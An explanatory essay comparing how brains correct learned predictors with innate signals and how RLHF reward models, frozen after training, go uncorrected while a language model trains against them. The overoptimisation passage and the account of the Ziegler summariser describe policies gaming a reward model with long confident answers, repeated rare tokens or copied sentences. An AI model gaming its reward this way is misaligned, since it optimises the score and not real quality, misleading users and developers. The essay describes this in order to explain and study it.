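# Correcting learned evaluators with ground truth, in brains and in AI

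## Learned evaluators and the signals that train them

A learned evaluator is a circuit or network that has learned to estimate how good a situation, action or output is. Brains contain many of them, and AI developers build them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluator learns from a signal called its *ground truth*, which training treats as correct, though it may be wrong. An evaluator that was accurate on last year's cases can be inaccurate on this year's, so its accuracy depends on whether it keeps receiving ground truth and how it uses it.

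If someone shouts "Fore!" and, half a second later, a ball quite often hits a golfer in the face, the golfer soon flinches involuntarily at the shout alone. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4: The short-term predictor* (2026) uses this example to introduce a circuit called a short-term predictor. The circuit has many inputs that carry whatever the brain is registering at the time, one output that commands the flinch, and a supervisor signal that becomes active when the ball hits. In the simplest version, learning strengthens the connection from any input that tends to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does. Irrelevant inputs do little harm because their connections never grow. The blow is the ground truth, and the *prediction error* is the difference between what the circuit predicted and what happened.

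The developers of a language model want it to give helpful answers, but nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. So they pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network, the *reward model*, on those comparisons, and use its scores to train the language model, which is called the *policy*. Like the golfer's flinch circuit, the reward model has learned to predict a verdict. Within a second of every flinch, a blow either lands or doesn't. But when the reward model scores an answer too highly, the policy ordinarily learns from that score without anyone looking at the answer.

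### Where the brain's ground truth comes from

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3: Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. These parts produce more or less random output early in life and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits produce the *innate signals*, such as those for pain, thirst or sweetness, that supply ground truth to the learning parts.

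An animal benefits from having both hardwired and learned circuits. A hardwired flinch, perhaps triggered by any shape that expands rapidly in the field of view, works from birth, before the animal has ever been hit. But no hardwired circuit can respond to the low ceiling of one particular cave that the animal's ancestors never entered. Nor can one respond to the idea "I am playing golf right now", because learning determines which neurons represent that idea, and the genome can't specify connections to neurons that aren't determined in advance.

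The innate circuits need their own sensory input for the same reason. Visual input goes to the superior colliculus in the brainstem as well as to the visual cortex, and taste goes to a nucleus in the medulla as well as to the gustatory cortex. A sweet taste can therefore register as sweet regardless of what the cortex has learned about food. The separation is not total, since in Byrnes's model innate circuitry also receives the learned predictors' output and sometimes overrides it.

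The broad division between learned and innate circuits has decent support. Byrnes points to infant rats that appear to suckle normally after surgeons have removed their cortex, though he calls this suggestive, not definitive. An essay on his work in the magazine *Asterisk* cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect a genome to put its detailed instructions. The essay also describes the theory's details as far from validated. It notes that the innate circuits keep some plasticity throughout life, though much less than the cortex does, so "fixed" here means "changes little within a lifetime".

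### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, uses two kinds of evaluation. A *reward function* defines what counts as good now, and a *value function* predicts how much reward is still to come.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Suppose the room is at 65°F, the heater is on and warms the room by one degree per step, and five steps remain. The current reward is 0, but the value is 3, because the thermostat will earn 0 at 66 and 67 degrees and 1 each at 68, 69 and 70. A system that considered only the current reward would have no reason to turn the heater on.

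Brains seem to need the same distinction between reward and value. Sweetness on the tongue is a reward in this sense, while the expectation of a meal is closer to a value. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 5: The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2024) describes how a short-term predictor inside a closed loop could produce that expectation, with an output that can amount to "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". TD stands for temporal-difference learning, a standard method that trains each estimate partly towards the estimate made a moment later, so that the earliest cue comes to predict the reward. Byrnes holds that some of these long-term predictors act as a *critic*, the usual name for a value function that helps to train a policy.

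The name "reward model" in AI is confusing because the model takes the place of a reward function but is itself a predictor. Its scores define what counts as good for the policy, but it learned to produce them by predicting what human judges would choose, and its predictions can be wrong. By contrast, a thermostat's reward rule cannot be wrong about whether the room is within two degrees of the target, as long as the thermometer works.

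### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and trains a policy on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard recipe, used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
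2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy, made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This step used no human labels.

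Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and people who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model only with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

They also pointed out that developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting comparisons on the newest policy and fitting a new reward model each time. In their own work, most of the comparisons came from policies at the imitation stage and only some from policies trained with PPO. The reward model had therefore been trained on relatively few answers of the kind that step 3 produces.

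Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy tries, and human judgement is expensive, so a learned reward model stands in for the human judges. Even with a reward model, a large language model needs thousands to millions of pieces of feedback, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). This approach assumes that judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, so a model needs fewer labels to become decent at judging than at writing.

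### How comparisons become scores

Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored answer's chance rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. The formula allows for noise, since a person may well pick the weaker answer when the gap is small. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3. A reward model's score for a single answer therefore has no absolute meaning. Comparing scores can indicate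 that one answer is better than another to the same prompt, but not that either is good.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the user preferred the second answer. If a reward model had scored the Ramaphosa answer one point higher, it would have given the user's choice a probability of 73%, and training would push the scores further apart in proportion to the shortfall, 0.27. If it had scored the Zuma answer one point higher, it would have given the user's choice a probability of only 27%, and the correction would be 0.73, nearly three times as strong. These figures follow from the usual training objective, which minimises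 the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice people made. The shortfall is a prediction error, as in the golf example, with the user's choice taking the place of the golf ball.

A reward model that fits its training comparisons well can still be wrong on other text. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish the reward model from what they call the oracular reward, an ideal function that would capture exactly what the human judges want and that nobody can observe. Many functions agree with the judges on every labelled example but disagree with one another elsewhere. The labelled examples cover only a tiny fraction of possible text. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can form about 10^45 sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but training can still lead the language model to produce them if the reward model scores them highly.

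Most RLHF implementations discourage this drift by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the *KL distance*, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the initial policy.

The penalty slows the drift but doesn't fix the reward model. If training is strong and long enough, the scores keep rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does earn higher scores, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores are a flawed measure of quality. His examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training.

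### The critic, and what corrects what

PPO adds another evaluator to step 3. This critic, also a large network, estimates at each token the reward that the finished answer will receive. In Lambert's example, an answer's final score is 0.73, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.45 at the start to 0.73 at the last token. The initial gap of 0.28, called the advantage in reinforcement learning, means that the answer scored higher than the critic estimated, so PPO makes its early tokens more likely. The same gap trains the critic to give a higher estimate next time.

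A critic thus receives corrections throughout training, but they come from the reward model. In InstructGPT-style training the critic begins as a copy of the reward model, according to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Even if people would have found the answer in Lambert's example poor, the critic learns to expect 0.73, and once it does so reliably its prediction error is zero. Some newer algorithms drop the critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for instance, has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In RLHF those scores still come from a reward model, so removing the critic doesn't remove the source of the error.

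| | Is it learned? | Is it fixed? | What corrects it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits (hypothalamus, brainstem) | No; the genome specifies them | Nearly, within a lifetime | Nothing within a lifetime, but they take input directly from the body and senses |
| The brain's learned predictors | Yes, from experience | No; they go on learning | Innate signals, often within a second |
| Reward model | Yes, from human comparisons | Usually, while the policy trains | Nothing during the run; new comparisons if developers retrain it |
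| Critic in reinforcement learning | Yes, during the run | No; it changes with each batch of answers | The reward model's scores, less any KL penalty |

In the table, the brain and the machine each have a fixed component and one that keeps adapting. The reward model is a learned approximation that serves as the reward function, and nothing corrects it while the policy trains against it. None of the learned parts in the brain's column has this combination of properties.

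Innate signals are also approximations, in a sense. Asterisk notes that rewards for survival or reproduction would arrive far too late to teach an animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards such as food, warmth and play. Sweetness stands in for nourishment much as a reward model's score stands in for a satisfied user. But the innate circuit that responds to sweetness did not learn to do so from a few tens of thousands of examples, and it has no training set for new experiences to fall outside. Innate circuits can be a poor guide to what is good for the animal and still consistently signal to the learned predictors whether the sweet taste or the blow they predicted came.

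The contrast also has limits on the AI side. For mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, developers increasingly train policies on the result of the check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training signal then need not be a learned estimate. Developers still use reward models for qualities such as tone, tact and helpfulness, for which the only available ground truth is what people think of the answer.

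## How innate signals keep retraining the brain's predictors

Byrnes calls the inputs to the golfer's flinch circuit its *context*. Each connection between a context line and the output strengthens or weakens depending on the activity and relative timing of three neurons (context, output and supervisor). Neuroscientists call this a three-factor learning rule. The supervisor's signal arrives too late to help with the current flinch but in time to change the next one.

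A supervisory signal gives more information than a reward. A mathematician whose proof fails learns only that it failed, and must find out what to do instead by trial and error. The flinch circuit receives the output it should have produced, so it can adjust in the right direction immediately. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervisory signals wherever suitable ones exist.

### How large each correction is

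The simplest rule for using a correction is the *delta rule*:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (ground truth − old prediction)

Suppose the golfer has learned to expect a blow after every shout, a prediction of 1.0, and then moves to a course with netting that stops every ball. Ground truth is now 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first harmless shout produces an error of −1.0 and lowers the prediction to 0.8. The second lowers it to 0.64, the third to 0.51, and the tenth to about 0.11. Each step is smaller than the last because the error is smaller.

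A higher learning rate lets predictions adapt faster but makes them noisier. If blows stop following shouts, the prediction halves in about three shouts at a rate of 0.2 and in about 34 at 0.02. If blows follow half of all shouts at random, the faster learner's prediction jumps by about 0.1 each time around the correct value of 0.5, while the slower learner's moves by only 0.01. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* uses grocery prices to explain why a learner might accept some of that noise. Prices drift upwards, so recent ones are a better guide to today's price, and an estimate that weights all past prices equally falls behind.

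A circuit can also learn faster from one kind of error than the other. Failing to flinch does much more harm than flinching at nothing. If blows follow one shout in ten, and the circuit learns nine times faster from an unexpected blow than from the absence of an expected one, its prediction settles at 0.5 instead of the true rate of 0.1. Several predictors with different ratios between the two learning rates can together represent a range of likely outcomes instead of a single average.

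When several cues arrive together, they share one prediction error. If the shout already predicts the blow perfectly and a whistle starts to accompany it, the error is zero and the whistle gains no predictive value. Psychologists found this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. The delta rule explains blocking well, but it is much worse at explaining why responses that seemed to have faded can return, because in the rule a correction erases the old prediction.

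### Predictors that supply their own ground truth

Many of the events an animal needs to anticipate are minutes or hours away, and it may get no ground truth in the meantime. Byrnes proposes a loop in which the predictor's own output serves as its training signal until ground truth arrives.

He illustrates it with digestive enzymes, which are more useful if the body starts making them before food arrives. A predictor outputs an amount to make. Innate circuitry usually passes this output through, so the body makes that amount and the predictor receives the same value as its supervisory signal. The circuitry overrides the predictor in two cases. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry increases production. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, it stops production. In both cases, the innate circuitry's value becomes the supervisory signal.

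Suppose a person is waiting at a table for lunch and the predictor proposes 0.3 units. The supervisor returns 0.3, as it would return any other proposal, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing, even over an hour. Then the person bites into some bread, and the innate circuitry overrides the proposal with 1.0. The error is 0.7, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the proposal for that situation rises to 0.44. If the next wait ends with no food and an override to 0, the proposal falls to 0.35. Over many meals, the upward and downward corrections come to cancel out, and the predictor's output approaches the average value of the overrides that will follow.

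So in an unchanging situation, the predictors learn only from overrides, however rare those are. Byrnes finds an example in a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. On Byrnes's reading, the boy's fear predictors kept producing the same output and innate circuitry kept deferring to them. Nothing changed until that circuitry overrode them and forced his body back to calm, which produced the error that retrained the predictors.

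This is one man's recollection, and nobody measured what happened in the boy's brain. But it suggests a way to distinguish Byrnes's model from the plain delta rule. Under the delta rule, every uneventful second on the ladder would count as a ground truth of zero, so fear would fade gradually, whereas in Byrnes's model it should stay high and then drop.

### When the situation changes

When the context changes, the predictor can also learn without an override. A new thought or sight changes its output, and the loop uses the new output as the training target for the old one. This is sensible if the animal has just learned something relevant, since its current guess should then be better than its guess a second ago.

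It is also the principle of temporal-difference learning. The textbook version computes an error at every step:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the predicted value of a situation, r is any reward that has just arrived, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds the learning rate times δ to V(now).

Suppose a tone comes before a light, and the light before a drop of juice worth 1. All predictions start at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and future rewards are not discounted. On the first trial, the juice raises the light's value to 0.2, but the tone gains nothing because the light still had no value when it appeared. On the second trial, the light's value of 0.2 raises the tone's to 0.04, and the juice raises the light's to 0.36. After the third trial, the tone's value is about 0.10 and the light's is about 0.49, so the tone has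 gained value even though juice never directly follows it.

The prediction moves back only one 0.3-second step per trial, and a month contains roughly ten million such steps. Byrnes argues that people can still plan holidays a month ahead because the context includes thoughts that last. For example, the idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite. Once a single lunch has linked that idea to food, the prediction is present from the start of the next bus ride, without having to move back through the intervening seconds.

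Byrnes's model departs from the textbook in two other ways. Textbook value is a sum of all future rewards, whereas his predictor estimates only the next override. The two agree in a game such as Go, which has one reward at the end. They differ for a stubbed toe that hurts for 20 seconds one time and 40 the next. A sum makes the second twice as bad, but people hardly remember the difference. Byrnes counts this in favour of his version, but grants that the textbook version could give the same result with a more complicated reward function.

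The other departure is that the brain should skip the update when an unrelated event interrupts a thought. For example, someone doing algebra might think of taking the square root of both sides just before a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. Whether or not the appointment is welcome, it is no evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea. Byrnes suggests that a brief pause in the firing of certain neurons in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, sets the learning rate to zero at such moments.

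Byrnes worked through the loop by reasoning and has not simulated it, and he calls the all-or-nothing switch a simplification. He proposes that the brain contains dozens to hundreds of these loops, for example for salivation, the stress hormone cortisol and goosebumps, along with a much larger one for overall good and bad that acts as the critic. Each would run from the striatum or a neighbouring region down to innate circuitry and back through dopamine neurons. He thinks the anatomy fits but says his evidence is not very solid.

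### Dopamine as an error signal

The idea that dopamine neurons carry a prediction error is much older than Byrnes's model and is based on recordings from monkeys. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in *Science* that the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely resembled δ. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, the cue triggered the burst and the juice no longer did. When the cue came but the juice did not, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. The formula gives matching results of 1 − 0 = 1 for an unexpected reward, 1 − 1 = 0 for an expected one and 0 − 1 = −1 for a missing one.

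Those recordings show a correlation. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning, using the blocking effect in rats. Rats normally learn nothing about a redundant cue because they already predict the reward. When the researchers used light to make dopamine neurons fire as the reward arrived, creating an artificial prediction error, the rats did learn about the redundant cue. Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators have found that individual dopamine neurons differ in how they weigh good and bad surprises, as they would if the brain kept a range of predictions instead of one average.

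This evidence doesn't distinguish Byrnes's overrides from the textbook sum, because both predict the same bursts and dips when each trial has a single drop of juice.

In 2022, also in *Science*, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues posed a more radical challenge. They proposed that animals mostly learn backwards. The learner waits for a blow and checks what came before it, rather than tracking how often a blow follows a shout. Suppose a golfer hears 100 shouts and suffers 25 blows, 20 of them just after a shout. Only 20% of shouts led to a blow, but 80% of blows followed a shout. The backward figure is much higher, and the golfer can learn it from 25 events instead of 100. A golfer who also knows how common shouts and blows are can calculate the forward figure from the backward one: 0.8 × 25 / 100 = 0.2.

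In this account, dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to a cause, and this signal only sometimes resembles a prediction error. The team reported that mice's dopamine response to unpredictable drops of sugar water grew with repetition. Under the standard theory it should not grow, because the drops never become more surprising.

Defenders of prediction error responded with an experiment for which the theories predicted different results. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second odour preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The team found that the retrospective model could not explain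 this pattern, but temporal-difference learning could if the model also represented the time between trials as a situation with its own value.

Namboodiri's laboratory found that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward when the rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. Over a fixed period, the researchers could remove up to 19 of every 20 pairings without slowing learning overall. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.2 does not predict this. One could change the rule so that its learning rate depends on the time since the last reward, but the retrospective model predicts the effect without modification.

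The proviso in Qian and colleagues' result matters as much as the result, because temporal-difference learning can fit many findings if the modeller is free to choose which situations the animal distinguishes. A good fit is therefore weaker support than it looks. For the present question, the two theories differ most in how they handle expected outcomes that don't occur. A forward-looking learner is corrected whenever an expected blow doesn't come, whereas a learner that looks back only when a blow arrives gets no correction from its absence and needs another mechanism to stop flinching.

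### Thirst: an estimate and its correction

Thirst is a rare case in which scientists have recorded both an estimate and the later signal that corrects it. Water takes tens of minutes to pass from the gut into the blood, but thirsty animals stop drinking long before then, after drinking about the right amount.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, studied mouse neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that senses the concentration, volume and pressure of the blood. They gave the neurons a protein that glows brighter when the cells are active and recorded the light through an optical fibre. The neurons were highly active after a night without water. Their activity began to fall at the first lick, had clearly dropped within a minute, and was back to baseline when the mice stopped drinking.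 Blood samples taken five minutes after the water arrived still showed no change in concentration. When the researchers silenced these neurons with light, dehydrated mice did not drink until about two minutes after the light went off.

The fall was thus an estimate of water that had not yet reached the blood. The sight of water, cues that the mice had learned to associate with water, and several hundred licks at an empty bottle did not cause it. Salty water caused the same fall as fresh water for about a minute, after which the fall reversed.

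*A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation* (Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues, 2019) showed that the reversal came from the gut. Osmolarity is the concentration of dissolved particles, here mostly salt. The team infused fluids directly into the stomach, bypassing the mouth. Water inhibited the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, and salt water activated them in proportion to its concentration, before the blood changed. When thirsty mice received salt in the stomach and then drank pure water, the neurons' activity fell during each bout of drinking and rebounded at the end, as if the mice had drunk salt water. The same dose of salt injected elsewhere in the body had no equivalent effect. Cutting the branches of the vagus nerve that run to the abdomen greatly weakened the signal.

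Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that thirst neurons receive three reports on the same drink:

| Source | When it arrives | What it reports | Effect on thirst neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth and throat | From the first lick | Volume swallowed | Rapid inhibition |
| Gut | After a minute or two | Salt concentration | Holds the inhibition, or reverses it |
| Blood | Over tens of minutes | Actual fluid balance | Lasting change |

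A Caltech team independently came to a similar conclusion. *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* describes how signals from gulping and from the gut reach the thirst neurons through anatomically distinct inhibitory circuits.

These responses could still be two reflexes, one that lowers thirst when water passes through the mouth and one that raises it when salt reaches the gut. Such reflexes would correct the animal's current thirst without changing its next estimate. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) reports that the estimate itself is learned. In sham drinking, an animal drinks but the water never hydrates it. At first, this still silenced the thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, but the effect faded with repetition. Experiments with salt water showed that the learning works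 in both directions. How much the mouth signal reduces thirst therefore depends on how well it has recently predicted hydration.

*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports the same weakening in a second group of thirst neurons in rats. The 2016 and 2019 experiments took place at the same university, so the dissertation is not quite independent confirmation.

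The new result is also hard to reconcile with part of the older account. In 2019 the mouth signal looked transient, and only the gut made the inhibition last. In sham drinking, however, the inhibition lasted for tens of minutes even though the water was never absorbed. One explanation that fits both results is that the brain keeps its estimate until contrary evidence arrives. Salt in the gut provides that evidence within two minutes, while a drink that leaves the blood unchanged provides it only slowly. This would be much like Byrnes's deferral followed by an override.

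### Hunger, hormones and the link to reward

Hunger works similarly, except that the neurons that drive eating are largely silent during the meal. AgRP neurons, a small population in the hypothalamus, become more active during fasting, and stimulating them makes mice eat voraciously. Yet they fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. Researchers were puzzled that silent neurons could drive eating. The paper's explanation is that the neurons release a longer-lasting signal whose effect outlives their activity.

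The size of the early drop predicts how much the animal is about to eat, according to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*. It also depends on the animal's need and on the calories that the food or cue signals. Feedback from the gut lets the neurons update the caloric value of a cue, according to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*. Hunger neurons therefore respond to learned cues at a distance, while the thirst neurons in the 2016 experiments responded only once water was in the mouth. Zachary Knight, who led the thirst work, told Scientific American that the logic of the two systems is otherwise very similar, with a fast estimate from the mouth or throat followed by a slower signal from the gut.

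Researchers have also measured a predictive response similar to the one in Byrnes's digestive enzyme example. It involves vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two neural circuits that adjust vasopressin release when an animal eats or drinks, before the water level of the blood has changed.

To train evaluators throughout the brain, innate signals also have to reach the circuits that learn about reward, and the evidence for this is patchier. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* says that water, and cues that predict it, trigger dopamine signals in thirsty mice, but that it is still hard to form an integrated view of how the representation of thirst shapes behaviour. The Caltech team found that drinking released dopamine but activating neurons that quench thirst did not, so relief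 from thirst and the reward of drinking are at least partly separate.

In a 2022 *Nature* paper, James Grove, Knight and colleagues reported that some of a mouse's dopamine neurons track the rehydration that happens tens of minutes after a drink, using information that arrives through the hypothalamus. Mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids hydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced dopamine neurons after the drink. This is close to what Byrnes's picture requires, which is an innate measurement of the body that changes a learned preference through dopamine neurons. For hunger, *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that mice learned to eat more in a particular place only if they had been fasting when they ate there before.

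The experiments show forecasts, late corrections and learning from the corrections, but nobody has yet recorded innate circuitry returning a predictor's own output to it as a supervisor, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's hypothesis. The experiments also do not show where the learning in the thirst system takes place. It might happen in a learned predictor that sends its output to the hypothalamus, as Byrnes would expect, or it might equally happen in the hypothalamus, as a change to one number for how much relief a mouthful of water should bring. Byrnes allows for a few such adjustable settings in innate circuits, including one in mice that raises aggression after repeated victories in fights and one in rats that raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages.

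### Climbing fibres in the cerebellum

The cerebellum has the clearest anatomical example of a supervisor. Each of its main output cells, the Purkinje cells, receives many weak inputs, which carry context, and one powerful input, the *climbing fibre*, which comes from a part of the brainstem called the inferior olive. According to a theory that David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito developed around 1970, the climbing fibre provides a teaching signal that changes the strength of whichever weak inputs were recently active.

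The standard test uses a rabbit's eyeblink. If a tone regularly precedes an irritation near the eye, the rabbit learns to blink at the tone, in time to protect the eye. The irritation activates climbing fibres, which normally fire at a low background rate. A learned blink briefly pushes them below that rate. In 2002 Javier Medina, William Nores and Michael Mauk used drugs to block the inhibition that causes this dip, and rabbits that then heard the tone alone did not unlearn the blink. When they blocked the fibres' excitatory input instead, the blink faded even though the irritation still came. A rise in climbing-fibre activity thus teaches the response, a dip removes it, and the background rate signals no error. Dopamine neurons also signal errors as rises and dips from a background rate.

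Byrnes accepts the mainstream view that the cerebellum does supervised learning. He is less happy with the usual description of the supervisor as a "motor error", because it doesn't explain how the cerebellum would know what counts as one. He proposes that the cerebellum contains around 300,000 short-term predictors, each of which learns to send some signal a fraction of a second before it would otherwise arrive. The signal itself, when it arrives, is the ground truth. R. C. Miall and colleagues published a similar theory in 1993. Byrnes has not simulated his version, and his wider model does not depend on it.

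If Byrnes is right, not every predictor in the brain needs an innate signal to train it. A cerebellar predictor may take its ground truth from a nerve in the leg or from the cortex. The cortex learns to predict sights and sounds from the sights and sounds that follow, which is why a person opening a cupboard notices at once that the hinge has been oiled. But this kind of learning cannot determine what is worth doing. A person who predicts that they will sing or dance, and then does so, has predicted correctly either way. To learn which was the better choice, the brain needs a signal about how good the result was, and on Byrnes's account such signals ultimately come from innate circuits.

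### Does the brain start from scratch?

Many scientists reject Byrnes's claim that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains machinery that evolved for particular tasks. Others describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, in which case newborns would start with a network that already partly works.

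The most detailed objection comes from a commenter in the discussion beneath Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2: “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). The commenter points out that the cortex contains orderly maps of the senses, which look alike in species that have evolved separately for up to 64 million years. Even when researchers sewed animals' eyelids shut from the start, neurons in the visual cortex still preferred edges of particular orientations. Edges have been part of the visual world for as long as eyes have existed, so it would be odd if evolution had not given the cortex a head start in detecting them.

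Byrnes replies that learning can begin before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and he suggests that these may serve as practice data, in which case a neuron could learn to detect edges before the animal has seen one. He also replies that a learning system can have a great deal of innate structure. Convolutional networks, a design for image recognition, are built to detect local patterns anywhere in an image, but they start with random connection strengths and have to learn every pattern they detect.

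He also thinks that fine wiring in some regions is random, so the genome could not set useful connections there in advance. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, the small cells that mix its inputs, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring. The commenter accepts this for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex, where connections between layers follow clear rules.

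Useful behaviour at birth doesn't settle the question either, because the brainstem could produce it. A newborn opossum, after less than two weeks of gestation, climbs to its mother's pouch and finds a teat. Another commenter thought this was too complex for a reflex, but Byrnes replied that the newborn might only need to follow a smell uphill and turn at random when it hits an obstacle.

If the genome gives rise to retinal waves, and the waves train the cortex to detect edges, it is partly a matter of taste whether edge detection is innate or learned. The commenter makes a similar point by asking at what moment, from the first synapses to birth and beyond, the brain is supposed to be in its starting state.

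However, the correction loop doesn't depend much on this dispute. Byrnes concedes that if some predictors were partly wired at birth, "learning from scratch" would be false, but the brain would still need a learning algorithm and signals to supervise it. A flinch circuit that starts out roughly right still has to learn to flinch under the low ceiling of a particular cave, and to stop flinching there if someone raises the ceiling.

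## What happens when a reward model is trained once and frozen

Developers usually freeze a reward model after training it, so any errors it has remain while the policy trains.

### Why developers freeze the reward model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on language models, compared refitting the reward model during training with fitting it once. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In the "online" setting, labellers judged the current policy's outputs throughout the run, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. In the "offline" setting, labellers judged only the original model's outputs, and the researchers fitted the reward model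 once.

On the style tasks, with 5,000 comparisons, people chose the offline model's continuations about as often as the online model's. But on summarization, with 60,000 labels for each setting, labellers preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. These comparisons were noisy. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online model trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

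Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended giving up online collection. Their system gathered labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once, so a bug in any of the three broke the whole run. Label quality was also hard to control, because by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. The summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, probably because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers had not intended the copying, and they blamed their failure to catch it partly on the online setting.

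They proposed a compromise in which researchers collect a batch of labels, fit the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adopted this approach, which left the researchers time to train the labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and give them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

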